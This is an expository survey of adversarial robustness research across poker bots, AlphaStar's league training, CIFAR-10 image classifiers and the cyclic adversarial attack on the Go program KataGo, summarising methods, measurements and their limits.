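$$R_{t+1}(a)=\max\bigl(0,\;R_t(a)+r_t(a)\bigr),\qquad p_{t+1}(a)=\frac{R_{t+1}(a)}{\sum_{b}R_{t+1}(b)}$$

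where $p_{t+1}(a)$ is the probability of choosing $a$ next time. If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are 0, 1 and 3, the player calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest. The $\max$ stops an action from building up a debt, so one that has looked bad for a long time comes back into use as soon as it does well. As the rounds go on, the two strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

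The computation used 200 machines with 24 processor cores each and ran for 68.5 days, or about 900 core-years. It made 1,579 passes over the whole game, so each side trained against only 1,579 versions of its opponent. By comparison, even a toy poker game with 288 decision points has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. So few opponents were enough because each one was a complete strategy, and the algorithm learned from it at every decision point.

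Bowling and colleagues measured the result by its exploitability, which is how much a perfect attacker gains compared with perfect play. For a strategy $\sigma$, it is

$$\varepsilon(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$$

where $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is the average amount $\sigma$ wins against an opponent $\tau$, and $v$ is what a perfect strategy would win against its own worst opponent. Poker researchers count in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A program that folds every hand loses 750 of these units per game, and a strong professional hopes to win about 50. The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986.

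That edge is small enough for luck to hide. If a perfect attacker played 200 games an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years, the strategy would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead after those 61 million games. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved".

The figure of 0.986 comes from an exact best response, so it does not depend on anyone's list of opponents. Until a few years earlier, most researchers thought this calculation was infeasible. The obvious method visits every state of the game, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time to 76 processor-days, or about a day on 72 processors. Their program follows only the bets and cards that both players can see, and at each point it evaluates together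 all the hands a player might hold. It also treats suits as interchangeable where they make no difference, and divides the game into 24,570 pieces that processors can solve separately.

### What tournaments missed

Once Johanson and colleagues could compute a program's worst-case loss, they did so for programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, had beaten Hyperborean by only 3 thousandths of a big blind per game. A perfect attacker would have won 300 thousandths per game from Rockhopper and 135 thousandths from Hyperborean. Performance against the competition's list of opponents was a poor guide to performance against the worst-case opponent.

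These programs had learned a simplified poker that treated similar hands as identical. Dividing hands into finer groups usually lowered exploitability in the real game. However, with longer training on a fixed simplification, the strategy kept improving in the simplified game while its exploitability in real poker eventually began to rise slowly.

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, can have more than $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes an attacker that approximates one with little computation. It can query the defender's strategy, and after each action it updates the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the defender might hold. It then makes whichever bet would win the most if nobody bet again.

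This attacker looks only one action ahead. Against a program that always calls, it wins 34 big blinds per hand, or 49 if it waits until the last two rounds to bet, while a perfect attacker would win about 50. Despite its short lookahead, it won several big blinds per hand from the competition programs, all of which would have lost less by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the matches between the top three programs all had margins below 0.024 big blinds per hand.

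Lisý and Bowling traced most of the weakness to the grouping of hands. The programs covered similar hands as a group, and the attacker profited from differences between hands in the same group. Grouping saves effort, but it gives adequate coverage only if an attacker cannot exploit the differences it ignores.

### A league for StarCraft II

A StarCraft II player has around $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game runs for tens of thousands of steps, so nobody can search the game completely or compute an exact best response in it. For large games, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues suggest replacing the perfect attacker with one trained against the fixed defender using search and reinforcement learning. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, as Lisý and Bowling's method did.

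A developer who cannot prepare a program for every opponent might train it against itself, but the program can then cycle through strategies without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock discovers paper, then scissors, and then rock again, each beating the one before. StarCraft has similar cycles, because a strategy that beats one style of play often loses to another.

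DeepMind researchers designed the training of their program AlphaStar around this problem, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. They then entered a league, a growing collection of opponents that keeps frozen copies of earlier agents. Three kinds of agent trained in the league at the same time.

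The main agents were the ones DeepMind intended to use. They played 35% of their games against themselves, 50% against past members of the league, and 15% against old opponents they had forgotten how to beat and strong past exploiters. DeepMind weighted the choice of past opponents by $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent and $p$ is a positive constant. With $p=2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

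Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. When a main exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or ran out of time, the league stored a frozen copy and reset the exploiter to the original imitation of human play, from which it trained to find another weakness. Because a main exploiter didn't have to beat any other opponents, it could specialise in a tactic that a sensible opponent would exploit.

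League exploiters trained against all past members of the league to find strategies that none of them could counter. The league stored a copy of an exploiter when it beat every past member more than 70% of the time, or after a time limit. Each time a copy was stored, the exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset.

StarCraft has three races, or factions, which need different strategies. For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, so twelve agents were learning at once. Over 44 days, with 32 specialised processors for each agent, the league produced almost 900 distinct players. It resembles the double oracle algorithm, but its searches are approximate and its method of weighting old opponents takes less computation.

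### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the parts of the league in shorter runs on one map and with one race. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues used, the total gain of 284 points means winning about two games in three against the version without exploiters. A separate measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% to 62% across the same three versions.

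The test opponents included exploiters from an earlier full league, so the test may have favoured leagues that trained with exploiters. Still, adding opponents trained only to find faults produced large gains.

Keeping old opponents also mattered. An agent that trained only against its current self had almost the same rating as one that also played past versions, 1,519 compared with 1,540. But its win rate against its most difficult past opponent averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent, so the ratings alone didn't show how much it had forgotten.

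DeepMind then had the main agents play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. The final versions won 61 of 90 games and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

These results provide little evidence about the worst case, because AlphaStar's opponents did not know who they were playing and could not study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

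### What later work found

AlphaStar's weaknesses were already visible in the games DeepMind published. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers near the opponent's base at the start of the game. They attribute these losses partly to how rarely AlphaStar sent units to scout its opponent.

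DeepMind had tested for this strategy. It had kept 17 human-style strategies out of training, including a cannon rush, and the main agents improved against this group as training went on. But human players carried out the cannon rush in ways that still worked.

The two teams also interpret a similar trend differently. In the original league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their rebuilt system, but concluded that the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses, since each had to search an enormous space from the same starting point against an ever stronger opponent. Both explanations may be partly right, and a falling attack success rate inside a training factory is not enough to tell them apart. The cannon rush games suggest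 that the exploiters had missed something.

Huang and colleagues addressed this by directing exploiters toward particular strategies. Some exploiters started from the main agent's parameters and refined the details of the strategies with which it won most often. Others started from a model trained to imitate human play and practised the strategies that the main agent had explored least. They also trained their agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for useful scouting.

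The resulting program, ROA-Star, played repeated matches against four professionals. It drew 10–10 with two of them, beat a third 12–8 and beat the fourth, the world's second-ranked professional playing that race, 3–2. Overall it won 35 games and lost 30. These players could learn from one game to the next, so the matches come closer to measuring exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous ones. No player found a trick that won nearly every time, but a few dozen games are too few to rule one out.

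Training a new attacker against a frozen agent is a harsher test. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games, tested an agent from a league of this type this way, training the new opponent until it stopped improving. The opponent beat the agent about 94% of the time. People could also beat such agents fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moments. The league had used only about 650 million training steps, fewer than AlphaStar's main agents took between two saved copies, so this result is evidence about small leagues. It does show that a league can make agents more robust than single-player training does and still leave them easy to exploit.

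A longer fixed list of test opponents would help only up to a point. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) evaluates StarCraft agents trained from recorded games and scores their robustness by their worst result against a set of reference agents. It notes that equilibrium play would maximise this score if the set contained every mixed strategy, which no practical set does.

### How many opponents each level of skill needs

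AlphaStar needed many opponents because of cycles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) tried to work out how many opponents a game requires. They picture strategies stacked by skill, with the width at each level showing the variety of styles that beat one another in cycles. The stack is shaped like a spinning top because few strategies lose to everything, few are close to perfect, and a huge number are mediocre.

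In the simplest version of the theory, the top consists of separate layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. A trainer keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats them all. In a layer that contains only rock, paper and scissors, a trainer who keeps one opponent can cycle through the three forever. If the trainer keeps all three, no strategy in that layer beats them all, so the next one has to come from a higher layer.

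The number of opponents needed at a given level is therefore the number of distinct strategies in that layer. A population entirely below the widest layer needs as many members as that layer has strategies, but once at least one member has passed that layer, the population only needs to be as large as the lowest layer it still occupies. Strategies in real games do not sort neatly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also prove a version for clusters of strategies that they compute from Nash equilibria. If the population contains a whole cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster.

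The middle can be extremely wide because players can signal through their moves. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then for any table of wins and losses among $2^n$ strategies, the game contains a set of strategies that produces exactly that table.

To prove this, Czarnecki and colleagues assign each strategy a number, encoded in its opening moves. The two players' numbers determine which result in the table they then play towards, with one losing on purpose if necessary. If the results in the table form a cycle, the game contains a cycle of $2^n$ strategies, because each extra bit doubles how many strategies can be numbered.

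In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, players can send at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, so the game has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, or about $10^{301}$. In ten minutes of StarCraft, players can send at least 36,000 bits.

No trainer could collect that many opponents, but a serious player would use few of these strategies, because they deliberately lose whenever the table specifies a loss. A learner that starts above the widest part of the top can avoid most of them, and Czarnecki and colleagues argue that imitating people lets it start there. AlphaStar's tests are consistent with this. The short training run without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for the version that made full use of it. However, human games also gave the agents long sequences of moves that they were unlikely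 to find by chance, so avoiding cycles doesn't explain the whole difference.

Experiments on small games broadly supported the theory. For each game, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on tiny boards, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents of varying strength and trained with populations of different sizes. Small populations cycled through strategies, while those above a critical size almost always reached the strongest one. No population was large enough in an artificial game made entirely of cycles, but training in an artificial game without cycles needed only a single opponent.

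The samples were very small compared with the games, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently. The StarCraft data came from AlphaStar's own league, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that its shape partly reflects how DeepMind trained the agents. A trainer also has no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without searching the whole game, and a trainer who could search the whole game could solve it directly.

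The narrow tip of the spinning top matters most to a defender and is also the least certain part. It suggests that a strong agent needs only a few varied opponents to keep improving. But a specialist that beats the champion and loses to ordinary players creates a cycle that extends to the highest skill level. A sample of generally competent agents will not contain such specialists unless someone trains them against that particular champion, as attackers later did with the superhuman Go program KataGo.

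## Image classifiers and small pixel changes

An attack on an image classifier is a single exchange in which the attacker alters a picture and the classifier labels it. Researchers can state exactly which alterations they allow, so they have measured adversarial training more carefully on image classifiers than anywhere else.

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Developers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the usual threat model, the attacker knows the whole network, may change each number by at most 8, and succeeds if the network gives a wrong label. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and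 robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a network with ordinary training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

### Searching without listing

Each number can keep its value or move up to 8 steps either way, which gives 17 options. One photograph therefore has about

$$17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}$$

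allowed variants, or somewhat fewer if some of its numbers lie close to 0 or 255. There are only $10^{100}$ texts of 20 tokens. Yet projected gradient descent, the search that Mądry and colleagues used, often finds a damaging variant in about ten steps. Each step updates the change $\delta$ by the rule

$$\delta_t=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Bigl(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{t-1},\,y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

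The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the image's 3,072 numbers increases. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. The search uses only their signs, so each step changes every number by the same amount $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}$ limits the total change to any number to 8. A common choice is ten steps with $\alpha$ set to 2.

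In the straight-line approximation, where the loss has constant slopes $g_1,\dots,g_{3072}$, the worst allowed change moves every number by the full 8 steps and raises the loss by $8\sum_i|g_i|$. Changes too small to see can do so much damage because their effects add up. If each number raises the loss by only 0.0005 per step, all 3,072 together raise it by about 12, enough to take a network from near certainty in the right label to near certainty in a wrong one. The loss of a real network is curved, so the search makes several small changes and measures the slopes again after each.

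A training step with ten-step attacks takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Training on one-step attacks takes less computation but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on the simplest one-step attack, with pixel changes of up to 12 out of 255 instead of 8, had 80% accuracy on unaltered images but zero accuracy against a stronger attack. Networks that fail this way have typically become sharply curved around the training images, so a single straight step misses damaging changes that still exist.

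*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a guard against collapse to a fast adversarial training method that collapses in half of its runs. None of the four guarded runs collapsed, and their robust accuracy averaged 50.45%. The only method in the comparison that did better used multi-step attacks and required several times as much computation.

Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the final test. The usual test is AutoAttack, which combines two refined versions of projected gradient descent with a search for the smallest change that alters the label and a random search that uses no gradients. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one training method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% against 50 steps of projected gradient descent but 42.43% against AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on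 robust accuracy, since a better search might cause the model to misclassify more images.

RobustBench records cases in which a better search found attacks that AutoAttack, the standard one, missed. One entry added a filtering step to an already robust network and reached 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. An adaptive attack, which replaced the filter with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused attacks made against the network it was built on. But for most plain adversarially trained networks on the list, the best known attack beats AutoAttack by less than a tenth of a percentage point or not at all. This is decent evidence that AutoAttack misses little in such networks, though it depends on how hard people have tried to find better attacks.

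Attacks made for one network often work on another, so an attacker may not need access to the target. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, cite earlier work that found that these transferable attacks fill connected regions of about 25 dimensions. Splitting each dimension of such a region in two gives about 34 million cells, which a factory could test, but splitting each into ten gives $10^{25}$. A tester would also have to find all the regions first. Cox and Bunzel consider full coverage infeasible and suggest testing with attacks from several substitute networks, some similar to the target and some different from it.

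### Data and parameters as dimensions grow

A factory can find strong attacks on every training image and still produce a classifier that is often fooled by attacks on new images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted projected gradient descent on nearly all the training images. On the test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, which was then the best published result.

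They traced the problem to the amount of data, using a model simple enough to solve. Suppose that each example is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The average example is $\theta$ in the first class and $-\theta$ in the second. A typical entry of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, but each number in an example also includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. The noise makes any single number an unreliable guide to the class, but a classifier that combines all $d$ numbers can be reliable. With the right constants, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is wrong at most 1% of the time.

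Now let an attacker move every entry by $\varepsilon$. A natural classifier takes as its weights the average of $n$ training examples, with signs flipped for the second class. Each weight then contains an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. On a new example the correct label leads by a score of about $d$, and when the errors dominate the weights, the attacker can shift the score by about $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, the classifier holds out if

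$$\varepsilon\, d\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}<d,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\varepsilon^2\sigma^2\approx\varepsilon^2\sqrt d .$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robust learning therefore takes about $\sqrt d$ times as much data as ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method requires at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, so no other method can do much better. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55, and a training set of 50,000 photographs would have to grow to about 2.8 million. This is a rough guide at best, because photographs don't come from two Gaussian distributions and the constants are unknown.

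The proof of the lower bound needs only one fixed change for each class, so an attacker with two attacks is enough to create the demand for more data, without the $10^{3780}$ variants. The extra demand disappears if every number in the data is either $+1$ or $-1$, because a classifier can round each altered number back to the nearer value. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why networks reach about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white.

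*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows that a network needs about $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ data points smoothly, where $d$ is the number of values in each input. Smoothly here means that a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the output. Fitting the points without this constraint takes only about $n$ parameters. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or roughly 154 million. Some current networks are larger than that, so the result doesn't rule out a robust one, but having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness.

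The theorem assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. High-dimensional Gaussians have this property. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the second assumption and allows any data in a bounded space. It proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ on the steepness of the fitted function, where $p$ is the number of parameters. This bound has no factor of $d$, so for arbitrary data it shows only that a smooth fit needs about $n$ parameters.

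Photographs may also have far fewer effective dimensions than 3,072, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured this with the participation ratio,

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along the $j$-th independent direction. If the images vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 2. For the photographs in one CIFAR-10 class it is about 10, and a second method gives about 20. Putting 20 into the two formulas in place of 3,072 cuts the data from 2.8 million photographs to about 220,000, and the parameters from 154 million to a million.

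Neither theorem justifies that substitution, and the attacker can use all 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues also measured the set of images that a non-robust network assigns to one class with high confidence. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 dimensions and don't look like cats to people. A region that extends in so many dimensions passes close to almost any photograph, so a small change to the pixels is enough to move the photograph into it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the simplicity of photographs helps a defender only if the network learns to ignore the directions in which photographs hardly vary. Even the most robust networks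 in the study were far from doing so.

### How far scale can go

If data and parameters are what robust classifiers lack, developers can supply more of both. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality, and attacked each training image with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then fitted the loss with the formula

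$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that remains however large they get. (Here $\alpha$ is a fitted exponent, not the step size of the attack.) Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The fitted formula also predicted the loss on datasets that they had left out of the fit.

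They used it to choose better settings. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier record-holder with 267 million by about one percentage point. Their largest network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The previous record for robust accuracy was 71.07%, and a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04% on RobustBench.

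The same formula predicts that even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human performance is also about 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading processors. Their best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

The human estimate comes from three members of the research team, who looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network and labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. The resulting human accuracy of 90.46% assumes that people would label all the other test images correctly. Because the attacks weren't designed to fool people, this figure measures how often the attack leaves a recognisable picture, not how robust human vision is.

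Some of the images no longer showed their original subject. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and the language model GPT-4 to class 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid. In 39% of these, the picture showed another class clearly enough that most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So even under the field's most clearly defined threat model, some correct answers count as failures. Preliminary results suggest that the attacks used in training also create invalid images, in which case the factory teaches the network some wrong labels.

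Progress since 2024 has been slow, as the scaling laws predicted. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy with a different type of network. Their large model scored 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 rounds of training, and five times as much training added less than three points. That result does not appear on RobustBench, where the 73.71% network still held first place in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed the 73.71% network as first in June. Robust accuracy has risen 1.3 points in two years and is still about 15 points below the predicted plateau, so nobody has tested whether the plateau exists. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formula to one family of networks, and a better architecture or training method could change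 the curve.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracy of 82% to 94% for robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with a median of 99.44% for the ten best ordinary networks.

### Covering every variant by proof

A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for particular images, no allowed change alters the label. The proof covers all $10^{3780}$ variants of each of those images, even though nobody has generated any of them.

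One way to build the proof is to track ranges through the network instead of single values. The threat model gives a range for every number in the image. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0,a-b)$, where $a$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. Repeating this kind of calculation layer by layer gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will classify the image as "cat" under every allowed change.

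The range method takes little more work than running the network, but its ranges are wider than necessary. If $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $a-a$ is always zero, yet the method gives a range from $-0.2$ to 0.2 because it treats the two copies of $a$ as independent. These errors build up over many layers until the proof fails for images that are safe. Exact methods avoid the problem, but they can take impractically long on large networks, since proving that no attack exists is coNP-complete. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which limits what those networks can learn.

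RobustBench marks one of its CIFAR-10 entries, a five-layer network from 2020, as verifiably robust. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images withstand the attack without being proven robust. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, so it mislabels more than half of the unaltered photographs. A developer who chose it over the network at the top of the leaderboard would give up about 49 percentage points of clean accuracy in exchange for proven robustness on about a third of the images.

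### Changes outside the limit

The proof and the search both apply only to changes of at most 8 steps per number. Researchers call this an $\ell_\infty$ limit because it restricts the largest single change. An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a common $\ell_2$ limit is 0.5. Each limit allows attacks that the other rules out. Under this $\ell_2$ limit, an attacker could change one number by half its range, about 127 steps, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8 steps stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit but gives a length of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

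Robustness to one kind of change transfers poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leaderboard networks that developers had trained for the 8-step limit. Their robust accuracy was 23.5 points lower on average when an attacker could use the worst of several kinds of change. Developers can train against several kinds at once, with some loss of clean accuracy. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) includes a network trained against three kinds of change. Its clean accuracy is about 82%, compared with 90% for a network trained only for the 8-step limit, although the two also differ in architecture. Training against three kinds still leaves out many others. For example, rotating the picture or changing the lighting can move most of its numbers by far more than 8 steps without changing what it shows.

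The number of ways to search within a limit is also larger than the usual tests suggest. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, took eight well-known attacks apart into interchangeable components. They found four loss functions, three ways of choosing which numbers to change, three kinds of limit, four optimisers, and two optional steps that an attack could include or leave out. Every combination is an attack, which makes

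$$4\times3\times3\times4\times2\times2=576,$$

and 568 of these were new. They are new search procedures for familiar limits rather than new kinds of change. Which of them worked best varied with the dataset, the limit and whether the network had undergone adversarial training, so no single attack could stand in for the rest. A factory can easily run 576 procedures, but this count, too, depends on a list of components that the next inventive attacker may extend.

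*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) dropped the limit on pixel changes and searched images from a generative model. It looked for a generated picture of one class that the classifier would assign to another class chosen in advance. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the method succeeded for all 20 pairs of classes tested, with at most 650 attempts per pair. Random sampling succeeded for 85% of the pairs. Some of these successes may be the generator's mistakes, since a generated picture can be ambiguous or badly drawn. Still, even random sampling found many failures that remained after training against small pixel changes.

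### Scenes with a few dozen controls

Widening the attack space does not necessarily make it harder to search if the attacker's choices can be reduced to a small number of controls. Gibson and colleagues tested their method on artificial functions in which 5% of the space counted as failures. After 650 attempts in 10 dimensions, its learned map identified between 51% and 79% of the failure region, depending on the function. In 100 dimensions, the range was 19% to 41%.

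Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, applied this idea to whole scenes. They wrote four procedural generators, which are programs that turn a list of settings into a picture and its correct answer. Each generator has between 13 and 69 settings for things like lighting, furniture and a person's pose. Changing one setting can alter thousands of pixels, so the attacker can make changes that no pixel limit allows. The generators also keep the important objects visible, which avoids most of the invalid images that are a problem for pixel attacks.

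Even this smaller space is too large to list in full. If each of 13 settings had just ten values, there would be $10^{13}$ scenes. The simplest furniture generator produces 870 scenes per second, so listing them all would take about 360 years. Searching for difficult scenes is much faster because difficulty tends to change gradually as a light moves or a chair turns. During training, 16 searchers each kept a group of candidate settings and shifted it toward the scenes on which the network did worst. Every batch of 256 scenes contained 224 from the searchers and 32 chosen at random. The procedure regularly restarted searchers that had found little or had drifted too close to one another, which counteracts mode collapse.

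Nugent and Deng then attacked the finished networks much harder than the training had. They ran six search methods with a million attempts each, and tried the worst scenes found for each network on all the others. This came to 150 million attempts per task. Compared with training on random scenes, adversarial training cut the worst error found by a factor of 2.11 on average. In the task of locating a person's joints, the worst average error fell from 742 to 389 millimetres, but the typical error rose from 16 to 27 millimetres.

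The search still missed some weaknesses. In a repeat of one experiment, which had networks estimate which way each part of a surface faced, 2 of 15 trained networks made errors above 40 degrees on at least one scene. Other networks trained by the same method averaged errors of 15.7 degrees on those scenes, so the scenes were learnable. The searchers had probably given the two networks too little training on them. On the simplest furniture task, errors rose sharply under the strongest attacks.

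With so few settings, severe failures are easy to find, but Nugent and Deng can't confirm that any of them is the worst. Random sampling would eventually get arbitrarily close to the worst case, but nobody can say how long that would take without a limit on how abruptly the error can change between neighbouring settings. They therefore claim only to have reduced the worst error their search finds. They also leave open whether the gains carry over to real photographs, which contain things the generators cannot produce. The pose generator, for example, leaves out upside-down poses, so a network could pass every test and still fail on a person doing a handstand.

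## Go: a superhuman program trained against its attackers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Each of the 361 points can be black, white or empty, which gives $3^{361}$, or about $1.7\times10^{172}$, arrangements. About 1.2% of these are legal, which leaves roughly $2\times10^{170}$ positions, far too many for the methods that solved checkers and limit poker. David Wu, who created KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that even the 6 × 6 board has no rigorous solution.

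Go should suit a defender. The rules are fixed, an attacker has at most 362 choices per turn, and the loser is clear. Robustness and skill don't conflict in principle, because a perfect Go player would do well against every opponent, whereas robust image classifiers give up some accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best programs also play far better than any person. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore treated Go as a favourable test case in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tried three ways of defending KataGo against an attack that other researchers had already found.

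### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling every empty point next to it, which removes it from the board. In the cyclic attack, the adversary places a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few empty points left to fill. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, KataGo still rates itself as winning even many moves after the loss has become irreversible.

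KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network proposes moves and estimates who will win. The search plays out the proposals and applies the network to the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the attack by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. Under their threat model, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters, and it had to win with legal moves. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started with random parameters and would have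 lost almost every game against the full program, Wang and colleagues first trained it against older, weaker versions of KataGo. They switched to stronger versions as its win rate rose, and gradually let KataGo search more.

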